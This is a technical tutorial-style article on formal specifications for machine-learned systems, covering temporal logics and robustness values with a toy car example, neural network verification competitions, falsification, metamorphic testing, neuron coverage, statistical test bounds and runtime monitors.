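# Formal specifications for machine-learned systems: testing, runtime monitoring, enforcement, explanation, training and specification mining

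## Specifications, traces and the limits of proof

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can check whether a system meets it. For example, "while the car is moving, its distance to every object exceeds two metres" becomes a formal specification once somebody writes it in logic and fixes how to measure the distance. "Drive carefully" is too vague to be one. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that works with such specifications, developed around circuits and hand-written software. Its central aim there has been to prove that no run of the system can break the specification, usually by having a machine find the proof.

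That aim is hard to achieve for machine-learned systems. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody writes down the rule it follows. For most networks of practical size, nobody can prove much about all of their behaviour. But the same specification has several uses that do not require proof. These uses share a small vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from an example worked by hand.

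### A toy car and its traces

Suppose, for example, that a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of two integers, the gap d and the speed v. At each step the car brakes, keeps its speed, or raises it by 1. Braking lowers the speed by 1, but never below 0. If the new speed is v′, the gap becomes d − v′. The gap must never fall below 1.

A trace is the sequence of states, actions or signal values that one run produces. If the car starts at gap 12 and speed 3, keeps its speed for two steps and brakes for three, the gaps are 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 3 and the speeds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

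A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. "Brake if d ≤ 6, otherwise keep the speed" is a policy that produces exactly this trace. The usual mathematical setting for policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, rewards, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. The toy car is an MDP in which every probability is 0 or 1. On a wet road where the brakes fail one time in ten, braking at speed 3 would lead to speed 2 with probability 0.9 and leave the speed at 3 with probability 0.1. A reinforcement learner acts in an MDP and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. If the reward is the speed, it favors braking late or never and takes no account of the obstacle, so the specification has to include the obstacle.

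### Logics over traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from plain statements about one state, such as d ≥ 1, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that move along the trace:

- G φ ("always φ") holds at a position if φ holds there and at every later position.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds there or at some later position.
- X φ ("next φ") holds if φ holds one position on.
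- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. A system satisfies the formula if all of its traces do. Proof is difficult because it must cover every trace. The toy car's specification is G(d ≥ 1).

LTL assumes that traces never end, which suits a continuously running server better than a test drive. LTLf uses the same notation for finite traces, so "always" means up to the last state and "eventually" means by the last state. In LTLf, F(v = 0) holds over the six states above but fails if the last state is removed, even though a car still rolling at speed 1 may stop one step later. Moving from LTL to LTLf can change a formula's meaning drastically. In LTL, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, while in LTLf it means only that φ holds in the last state.

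Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to quantities that vary in real time. Its basic statements are inequalities over real-valued signals, and its operators can carry time bounds. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a typical requirement on a controller: whenever a variable x reaches a critical threshold γ, x soon falls back below γ. If "soon" means within two seconds, the formula is G(x ≥ γ → F[0,2](x < γ)). A simpler formula is enough for an automatic emergency brake. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the properties that make sense for such networks, gives it as G(the car is moving → distance to objects > Δ), where Δ is the minimum safe distance.

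G(d ≥ 1) is a safety property, which means that every violation shows in some finite prefix of the trace. Once the gap d is 0, no later state can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. F(v = 0) over infinite traces is a liveness property because a car that has not stopped yet may stop later, so no finite observation can refute it. The usual fix is to add a deadline, as in F[0,5](v = 0), which is a safety property because a violation is visible as soon as the deadline passes.

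Some requirements compare several runs of a system. If loan applicant A earns strictly more than applicant B and everything else is equal, one might expect A to get the loan whenever B does. This requirement is called monotonicity, and no single application can violate it. It is a 2-safety property, where a k-safety property is a safety property that compares k runs of the same system. Equal treatment of two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute is also a 2-safety property. A checker can run two copies of the system side by side, and Seshia and colleagues note that such pairwise properties are in theory not much harder to verify or test than ordinary safety properties. Demographic parity, which requires that the probability of approval not depend on a sensitive attribute, is not a k-safety property, because it concerns probabilities and no fixed number of runs can violate it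 outright.

### The robustness value

A verdict of true or false throws a lot away. A trace whose smallest gap is 1 and a trace whose smallest gap is 50 both satisfy G(d ≥ 1), and anyone who wants to search for failures, or to steer a learner away from them, needs the margin. The robustness value is a signed number that gives by how much a trace satisfies or violates an STL formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the value of φ at time t. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

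- for a predicate x ≥ c, ρ is x(t) − c, and for x ≤ c it is c − x(t);
- for "not φ", ρ is −ρ(φ, t);
- for "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t);
- for G[a,b] φ, ρ is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b;
- for F[a,b] φ, ρ is the maximum over the same range.

Without time bounds, the range runs to the end of the trace. The trace satisfies the formula if the value at time 0 is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is consistent with either.

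For the gaps 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 3, the predicate d ≥ 1 has the values 11, 8, 5, 3, 2, 2. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness value of G(d ≥ 1) is 2, which means every gap could have been 2 smaller and the specification would still hold. If the car instead brakes only when d ≤ 5, the gaps from the same start are 12, 9, 6, 3, 1, 0. Braking one step later lowers the robustness value by 3, to −1, and causes a collision.

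If we add a second requirement, F(v ≤ 1), to the first trace, its predicate has the values −2, −2, −2, −1, 0, 1. The maximum is 1, so "G(d ≥ 1) and F(v ≤ 1)" gets the smaller of 2 and 1, which is 1. This value is somewhat arbitrary because the minimum compares a distance with a speed. Measuring the gap in centimetres instead of metres may change which requirement sets the result. The sign does not change with the units, but the size means little unless the scales are chosen carefully.

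The robustness value is easily confused with local robustness, a term from the literature on neural networks. Local robustness is a property of a network f around one input x: for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x). An image classifier is locally robust at a photograph if no small change to the pixels alters the label. Unlike the robustness value, local robustness does not involve traces or time.

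### What a proof needs

For the toy car, proof is easy. Suppose the car starts at speed 3 with a gap of at least 4 and follows the policy "brake if d ≤ 6, otherwise keep the speed". While the gap exceeds 6, it shrinks by 3 per step, so the car first brakes at a gap of 4, 5 or 6. Braking from speed 3 reduces the gap by 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so the car stops at a gap of 1, 2 or 3. This proves G(d ≥ 1) for infinitely many starting positions without any test drives. The proof depends on its assumptions, though. From a gap of 12 and a speed of 4, the same policy takes the car through gaps of 8, 4 and 1 to −1.

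In the general scheme of Seshia and colleagues, a verifier takes a system S, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a run that breaks Φ. All three inputs can be supplied in a few lines for the toy, but each is hard to supply for a car with a camera and a neural network.

The specification Φ can be hard to write. In the emergency brake, a camera feeds images to a network that detects and classifies objects, and a controller acts on the result. The requirement on the whole car is one line of STL, but nobody knows how to write a specification for the network, because it would have to define, over raw pixel values, which images contain a car. Seshia and colleagues consider this very hard, if not impossible, for any task that mimics human perception. Bollig makes the same point about telling dogs from cats, and adds that anyone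 who could write the definition would probably not need the network.

The 2018 survey therefore separates system-level specifications, which cover the car together with its surroundings, from component-level specifications, which cover the network alone. System-level specifications are available for most engineered systems. One can work backwards from them to constraints on the network's inputs, but according to the survey, these constraints only guide a search for counterexamples and do not specify the network. Without a specification for the network, one cannot verify a large system in the standard way, by proving each part correct against its own specification and then combining the results.

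The component-level properties that people do write are partial. Besides monotonicity, they include semantic invariance (shifting or scaling the car in the picture leaves the answer "car" unchanged) and, above all, local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that local robustness is popular because it stays well defined for images and text, where a functional specification is impractical. But because it doesn't specify the correct label, a network that labels every image "car" satisfies it. Not every robustness failure matters to the vehicle, yet at this level a mislabelled tree on the horizon and a missed pedestrian at five metres are both just misclassifications. Seshia and colleagues proposed varying a description of the scene (which cars and pedestrians are present, and where) instead of the pixels, and requiring similar answers on the rendered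 images of similar scenes. That needs a renderer and an agreed measure of similarity between scenes, and they called the work so far very preliminary.

The missing definition is a problem for perception tasks, not for all learned systems. A network that sorts lists has the same complete specification as any other sorting program. A loan model is not part of a larger machine, so monotonicity and fairness requirements apply to it directly.

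### How far verifiers reach

An annual competition provides the best public measure of what verifiers can do with a given network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams, and the tables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) list 13 tools. Each problem instance consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the condition holds for the whole region or produce an input that violates it.

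The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with linear upper and lower bounds and carries these through the layers to the output. If the final bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a given neuron is active, and bounds each case again. The number of cases can double with every split, so the tool can run out of time.

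An overall score of 94% says little by itself, because difficulty varies so much between benchmarks. These are the winner's results on five of them, from Ladner and colleagues:

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
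| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and the network uses simple units that verifiers handle well. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder, even though their designers had already cut them to two or three layers and allowed each colour value to change by only 1/255. The organisers of that benchmark had also removed the easy instances beforehand, so 61.5% is a score on hard cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but this result deserves little weight because no other tool confirms it, the benchmark contains almost no violations that could expose a false proof, and ACT had ten errors recorded against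 it elsewhere in the competition.

Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained for certification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard-width network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and its answer is provably correct under all such changes for 66.0%. For the network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%. The winning verifier solved 63.3% of a selection of instances from these networks, weighted towards the harder ones.

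Proof already works for small controllers. Three tools solved all 12 instances in a benchmark of safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The property has to hold everywhere in a bounded state space, which is a far stronger requirement than robustness around a few test inputs. It is also becoming possible to check properties that compare runs. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could not express properties over several networks or several runs. Version 2.0, from 2026, added this ability. In a first set of 50 monotonicity instances on ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a violation in every one.

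Verifiers can give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count one by the winner, on a benchmark that deliberately hides counterexamples, and 94 results by NeuralSAT that were either wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had no recorded errors. The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a second program can check. Even a correct proof applies only to the file that the verifier reads. Alberti and colleagues point out that deployed systems often rescale their inputs in code outside the network, and that most tools reason about exact real numbers while the hardware rounds.

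Language models are well beyond the reach of these methods. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a short counting argument for why. A sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, query every text of up to n tokens, and the number of such texts grows exponentially in n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of ten tokens, that is about 10^47 queries. A verifier that reads the weights escapes this bound, but it still needs a set of inputs with enough structure to describe symbolically. At the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a proof for only one behaviour, the closing of quotation marks. The proof holds for a declared set of prompts and for a circuit that the researchers constructed, not for the mechanism that the original model had learned. The paper also gives a counterexample from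 outside the declared set.

### The uncertain environment

In the toy example, E is the single assumption that the obstacle stays where it is. If the obstacle instead creeps towards the car by 1 at every step, no policy can satisfy G(d ≥ 1), because even a stopped car loses its gap. But a proof that assumes the obstacle never moves does not apply to traffic. Any model of a real road has the same problem, because engineers do not know how many other road users there will be or what they will do. If the model allows them every physically possible move, some accident is always possible, and the proof fails for every car, however good. If the model is narrower, the proof may succeed, but someone must then check whether the model's assumptions hold on the road.

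Probabilities make the choice less stark where someone can estimate them, though the estimates also contain errors. Learning adds another assumption, because many theoretical guarantees about learned models hold only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Seshia and colleagues include this assumption among the things to specify and suggest writing it in a probabilistic programming language.

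### Uses short of proof

Checking a single run or decision against a specification is much easier than checking all possible runs. Testing searches for a run that violates the specification, often by falsification, which steers the search towards low robustness values. Monitoring checks the running system's trace against the specification as the trace grows. Enforcement blocks or replaces an action before it causes a violation, as a shield does for a learned driving policy. Explanation uses logic to identify the basis for a decision, such as a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee the prediction. Training turns the specification into a reward or loss that favours satisfying it. Mining infers a specification from traces, demonstrations, a trained network or text, which is useful when nobody has written one.

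## Testing a learned system against a specification

A tester needs much less than a verifier does, because a single run that breaks the specification proves that the system doesn't meet it. Choosing which runs to try is difficult, since even the toy car has infinitely many starting positions, and a simulated street has far more to vary than a gap and a speed. The robustness value helps because it shows which of two passing runs came closer to failing.

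### Falsification

Falsification, the search for low robustness values, works as a loop:

1. Pick a scenario, meaning a starting state and whatever the environment will do.
2. Simulate the system in that scenario and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness value of the trace.
4. If the value is negative, stop and report the scenario as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise pass the value to an optimiser, which proposes a scenario likely to score lower, and go back to step 2.

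Take the toy car with the policy "brake if d ≤ 6, otherwise keep the speed" and the specification G(d ≥ 1). Suppose the gap always starts at 12 and the search may vary the starting speed.

| Starting speed | Gaps along the trace | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 12, 8, 4, 1, −1, −2, −2 | −3 |

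An optimiser that starts at speed 1 and keeps moving in the direction that lowers the value reaches the crash on its fourth simulation.

The values change less smoothly if we hold the speed at 3 and vary the gap. Starting gaps of 12, 13, 14 and 15 give 2, 0, 1 and 2, because the result depends on where the car is when it first comes within 6 of the obstacle. The search reaches 0 at a gap of 13 and then stops improving. There is no crash to find here, because the policy is provably safe at speed 3 from any gap of at least 4. But the search would produce the same values if it were stuck in a local minimum and there were a crash elsewhere.

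Searches get stuck in practice. The experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) searched for violations in models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16. They used simulated annealing, an optimiser that sometimes accepts a worse scenario to escape a local minimum. The researchers picked formulas that this method could falsify in 55% to 90% of attempts, so the other 10% to 45% missed a violation that existed.

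Shared benchmarks show most clearly how much the choice of optimiser matters. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses 21 specifications from ARCH-COMP, a competition for falsification tools. One requires that a simulated car's speed not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. A scenario is a list of ten numbers that set the throttle at seven evenly spaced times and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds and a robustness value of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.21, so it is a counterexample.

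Their optimiser is a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Its prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the recent scenarios with their values. A language model can infer what an input does from the word "throttle", whereas a numerical optimiser has to discover this by trial. In all ten runs, gpt-5-mini found the speeding violation on the first simulation. Uniform random sampling never found it in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

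The language model ranked first or joint first on 14 of the 21 specifications. On four others it found no violations in any run, though it was allowed only 100 simulations and the other tools 1,500. A guided search can also do worse than an unguided one. On one specification for a neural-network controller, the language model succeeded in one run out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten and needed about 39 simulations on average. For each of the 21 specifications, at least one tool found a violation in every run, so every failed search missed a violation that existed.

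### VerifAI and Scenic

The pixels of a camera image are hard to search over, and nobody can write a specification over them. VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, avoids both problems by searching over descriptions of the scene and checking a specification of the whole vehicle. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. A controller uses this estimate to steer. A suitable specification is that the aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than 10 time steps.

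The user describes the possible scenes in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for the surroundings of a vehicle or robot. The 16-line runway program sets the time between 6 am and 6 pm, makes it rain in a third of the scenes, with only certain cloud types allowed when it rains, and puts the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, pointing up to 30 degrees off course. VerifAI draws a scene from this program, a flight simulator renders it, the network and controller steer, and a monitor scores the trace. VerifAI's samplers are either passive, spreading the scenes evenly, or active, using earlier scores to look for scenes that score worse.

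A counterexample then consists of a time of day, a cloud type and a position, which is much more useful to an engineer than a pattern of pixels. In earlier work with Boeing, researchers used VerifAI to find failures of TaxiNet and diagnose their causes. They retrained the network on synthetic images, which removed several failures.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent falsification study of road driving. It collects 19 driving rules, from "no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists" down to passenger comfort, and gives each a formula or objective and a score for how badly a run violates it. The rules have priorities. A broken rule adds 2^m to a run's error value, where m is the number of rules that rank below it, so breaking one rule always counts for more than breaking all the rules below it. The study then rescales the error value to run from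 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (all broken).

The researchers tested two drivers in the MetaDrive simulator: a hand-written planner that follows a preset path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They used 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents, which they reconstructed from Californian collision reports with the help of a language model. For each scenario, the falsifier drew 30 sets of parameters, such as speeds and braking force, using the scores of earlier sets to choose later ones. That makes 6,810 simulations per driver, or about 38 hours at 20 seconds each.

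| Scenarios | Planner: runs with a broken rule | Learned policy: runs with a broken rule | Planner: average error value | Learned policy: average error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

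The percentages count runs that break any of the 19 rules, even just by drifting from the centre of the lane, so they are not crash rates. The error values are more informative. The learned policy's average error is slightly higher than the planner's in ordinary traffic, but roughly half the planner's or less in the near-accidents.

The individual failures are probably more useful than either average, because they show faults that an engineer would fix in different ways. In one scenario, the car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. With some parameters the car fails to yield and collides, and with others it avoids the collision by swerving out of the drivable area.

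The results also depend on how the rules are written. Chang and colleagues compared their rulebook with human judgements about which of two trajectories is better and found 80.9% agreement. The median human annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. When they judged "correct side of the road" by the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference flipped for 69 pairs of trajectories.

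### Testing pairs of runs

Many learned systems have no simulator and no obvious right answer to compare their outputs with. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, calls this a "particularly pernicious instance" of the oracle problem, the lack of any independent source of correct outputs. For example, a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay because it does not already know.

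k-safety properties offer a way around this, because they concern the relation between outputs and not the outputs themselves. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, put the monotonicity requirement on loans this way: a model that refuses an applicant should still refuse if the applicant's income falls. A test is a pair of applicants. The tester takes a real applicant from the data, copies the record, lowers the income in the copy by a random amount and discards the pair if the new income makes no sense. The model then decides on both. If it refuses the original and approves the poorer copy, the pair is a violation, and nobody had to know whether either applicant deserved the loan. If it approves the original, the pair passes automatically.

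This technique, in which a known change to the input determines how the outputs must relate, is called metamorphic testing. Christakis and colleagues built a small specification language, NOMOS, in which the user writes the change to the input, any preconditions and the required relation. A translator turns this into a test program. A specification can relate more than two runs. For example, lowering the ground should never worsen the outcome for a simulated moon lander that learned to land by trial and error, because it leaves more time. The engines behave randomly, so each test runs ten landings from the original start and ten from the easier one, with the same random seeds. This is called a 20-safety property because it relates 20 runs.

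The researchers wrote 32 properties for models of tabular data, images, speech, hotel reviews and control tasks, and ran 5,000 tests per property with each of ten random seeds. They found violations of 26 properties. The income rule was only an illustration, but they tested similar rules on a German credit dataset. Under one rule, a worse credit history must not make approval more likely. The neural network broke this rule in 78 distinct tests per 5,000 on average, and a decision tree broke it in 8. Under another, asking for a larger loan must not make approval more likely. The tree broke that rule 122 times and the network never did.

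As Christakis and colleagues note, even a perfectly accurate model could violate such a property, for instance because the lenders whose decisions it learned from were inconsistent. A pass can also mean very little. A model that refused every applicant would satisfy the income rule, and of the six properties that no model violated, four held because the models almost never used the feature in question.

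### Neuron coverage

None of these methods provides a rule for when to stop testing. Programmers often stop when their tests have run every line of the code, because a bug in a line that no test runs will go unnoticed. This rule doesn't help with a neural network, because every input runs the same few lines of matrix arithmetic.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. If one test activates the first two of a network's four neurons and another activates the second and third, coverage is 75%. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies the measure by the same analogy with lines of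 code.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak because a line of code can be wrong by itself, while a network's output depends on combinations of neurons. A hundred neurons have 2^100 on-off patterns, yet two tests could be enough to switch every neuron on at least once. *DeepXplore*'s results suggest this problem, since the ordinary test set for a malware-detection dataset already reached 100% coverage. Once coverage reaches 100%, the measure can't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one.

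Critics also checked whether coverage is related to anything testers care about. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. This is evidence against coverage as a sign of quality, but robustness to small changes is different from the number of faults that a set of tests exposes. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites works that raise the doubt more directly, including one titled "Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?" and another on the same question for deep reinforcement learning.

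One reply is to measure coverage more finely. For example, k-multisection coverage divides the range of values each neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also describes criteria for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, such as whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of the other. These criteria address part of the objection about combinations and are much harder to saturate. Instead of counting neurons, other researchers measured how unusual a test is compared with the training data.

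A more modest defence of coverage is that it helps generate tests, even if it can't certify them. The DeepXplore tool searched for inputs that made several networks disagree while also raising coverage, and according to Zhang and colleagues it revealed thousands of incorrect behaviours in driving networks. But the disagreement exposed the errors, so this result is little evidence of what coverage contributed. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six coverage measures side by side, partly so that developers can compare them and inspect a model's internals, which seems a reasonable use. Using a coverage score to decide when to stop testing is much harder to defend, since no formula converts the score into a probability of failure.

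### What passing tests show

Random tests do give such a probability. Suppose the system fails with probability p in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. We want the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

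If a system passes N independent tests without failure, its failure probability p is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.001. Any p above the bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The 95% describes the method, which will give a false bound at most one time in twenty. A single failure among the 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.0016.

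Tests that find no failures can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. One of the NOMOS properties says that more prior offences must not lower the predicted risk that a person reoffends. The neural network violated it in 0.5 distinct tests per run of 5,000, averaged over ten runs, so at least five of the runs must have found no violation even though the model breaks the rule. In the speeding example, the random sampler found no violation in up to 15,000 simulations, which bounds the share of violating inputs at 0.0002, yet full throttle still breaks the specification. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and strictly the tester has to start again after every change to the software.

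The main condition is that the tests follow the same distribution as the scenarios met in use, which software engineers call the operational profile. Falsification runs deliberately break this condition. They are neither independent nor representative, because the optimiser uses previous results to choose each scenario and searches for dangerous ones. If 900 out of 1,000 such runs end in a crash, this does not mean that the car crashes on 90% of its trips. Similarly, 3,000 runs without a failure do not establish the bound of 0.001, because most of them may have been near one local minimum.

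Suppose the toy car starts at speed 4 on one trip in a thousand and is safe on all others. The falsifier finds the crash in four simulations but doesn't measure how often it will happen. Random testing does measure this, but it needs about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing the crash even once.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that frequency matters for debugging as well. It cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds only faults like these can take up engineers' time without making the system noticeably safer, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that matter most. But the paper concludes that neither kind of testing is always better.

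Directed tests can still support an estimate of the overall failure probability if someone knows how common each type of scenario is. Suppose rain at night makes up 2% of driving, and the car fails in 10% of random tests of that type and in 0.1% of all others. The overall failure probability is then about 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.003. The tests within each type must be random, and the 2% must be right. The frequencies in a Scenic program must also be right if random draws from it are used for an estimate. Any bound from the runway program above would apply to an airport where it rains a third of the time.

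### From the simulator to the road

Testing in simulation also relies on the simulator behaving like the world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a real self-driving car at a test site in Concord, California. They built a detailed digital copy of the site, including the bumps in the road, and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, pauses and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. VerifAI sorted the simulated runs into safe and unsafe, and the researchers then repeated some of them at the real site with a pedestrian dummy.

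Of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. This is a good result for finding faults, because track time is expensive and most of the predicted failures were real. It is weaker as evidence of safety. About one in fifteen of the cases that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track, which is 67 times the bound of 0.001 that 3,000 clean simulations would give. The comparison is rough, because it covers a single manoeuvre and the researchers chose representative cases instead of drawing them at random. But even a mismatch a tenth as large would matter more than the statistical uncertainty in the bound.

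Running more simulations does not shrink this error. Repeated simulations of the same case did not always give the same result either, because the driving software behaved slightly differently between runs. Zhao and colleagues write that there is still no rigorous way to measure a simulation's fidelity and translate it into a risk. Tests before deployment also miss some conditions entirely, and Zhang and colleagues mention lost data and delayed calls. They add that test data usually do not fully represent future data, so they count checks on the running system as part of testing.

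## Monitoring behaviour against a temporal specification

Testing usually ends before a system goes into service, but a monitor can keep checking the system's trace afterwards. The monitor needs no model of the system and no access to the network's weights. The step in the falsification loop that scores each finished trace is a simple monitor. On a live system, however, the trace is still growing, so the monitor has to give a verdict on an unfinished run.

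### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, handle unfinished runs with three verdicts. Given the events so far, an LTL formula is

- true if every infinite continuation satisfies it;
- false if no continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive otherwise.

They argue that two verdicts would mislead, because it matters whether a requirement is settled or could still fail.

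Take the requirement that a car must not move until its sensors are calibrated, or ¬m U c. The monitor comes from the formula in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite graph of states that accepts an infinite trace if some path along it visits an accepting state infinitely often. This one starts in "waiting" and stays there while the car is still and uncalibrated. When c holds, it moves to the accepting state "done" and remains there. It has no transition for an uncalibrated car that moves.
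2. Do the same for the negation. This automaton also starts in "waiting", which is now accepting because a car that nobody ever calibrates breaks the requirement. It moves to "broken", also accepting, if the car moves uncalibrated, and it has no transition for c.
3. In each automaton, delete every state from which no infinite trace can be accepted. Here there are none.
4. Run both automata on the events and keep track of the states that each could be in. If the first has no state left, the verdict is false. If the second has none left, it is true. Otherwise it is inconclusive.

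While the car is stationary and uncalibrated, both automata stay in "waiting" and the verdict is inconclusive. If the car is then calibrated, the second automaton has no state left and the verdict becomes true. If the car moves before it is calibrated, the first automaton has no state left and the verdict becomes false. The true and false verdicts are final, and step 3 ensures that they come at the earliest possible event.

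The pair of automata can be merged into one machine that takes a single step per event. Its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because translating the formula and tracking sets of states can each increase the size exponentially. This is rarely a problem in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of common specification patterns, and almost all the LTL monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. The events can be anything a program can log, including the tool calls of a language-model agent.

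The order of events may be an accident of scheduling. If a camera process and a radar process run independently, either message may arrive first, and a carelessly written formula may hold for one order and fail for the other. In *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, Leucker (2025) builds three-valued monitors for a logic in which such orders are equivalent by definition, so the verdict is the same for all of them. In the worst case, however, the monitor's size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

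### Requests and deadlines

The monitor for the safety property G(d ≥ 1) can output "false" but never "true", and the reverse holds for the liveness property F(v = 0).

Some formulas never get a verdict. One example is G(request → F answer), which means "every request is eventually answered". Whatever has happened so far, the trace could continue with an answer and no further requests, which satisfies the formula, or with a request that never gets an answer, which violates it. The monitor therefore outputs "inconclusive" forever, however long a request has been waiting.

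Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no conclusive verdict is possible after it, and a formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an inconclusive verdict alone doesn't make a prefix ugly, since the next event may lead to a conclusive one. For the request formula, even the empty prefix is ugly. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018), 44% of the formulas in Bauer and colleagues' experiments are not monitorable.

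Monitorability also does not guarantee that a monitor will report every violation. The formula "G(d ≥ 1) and F(v = 0)" is monitorable because a crash can still produce the verdict "false" at any time. But if the car keeps its distance and never stops, it violates the formula and the monitor never reports it.

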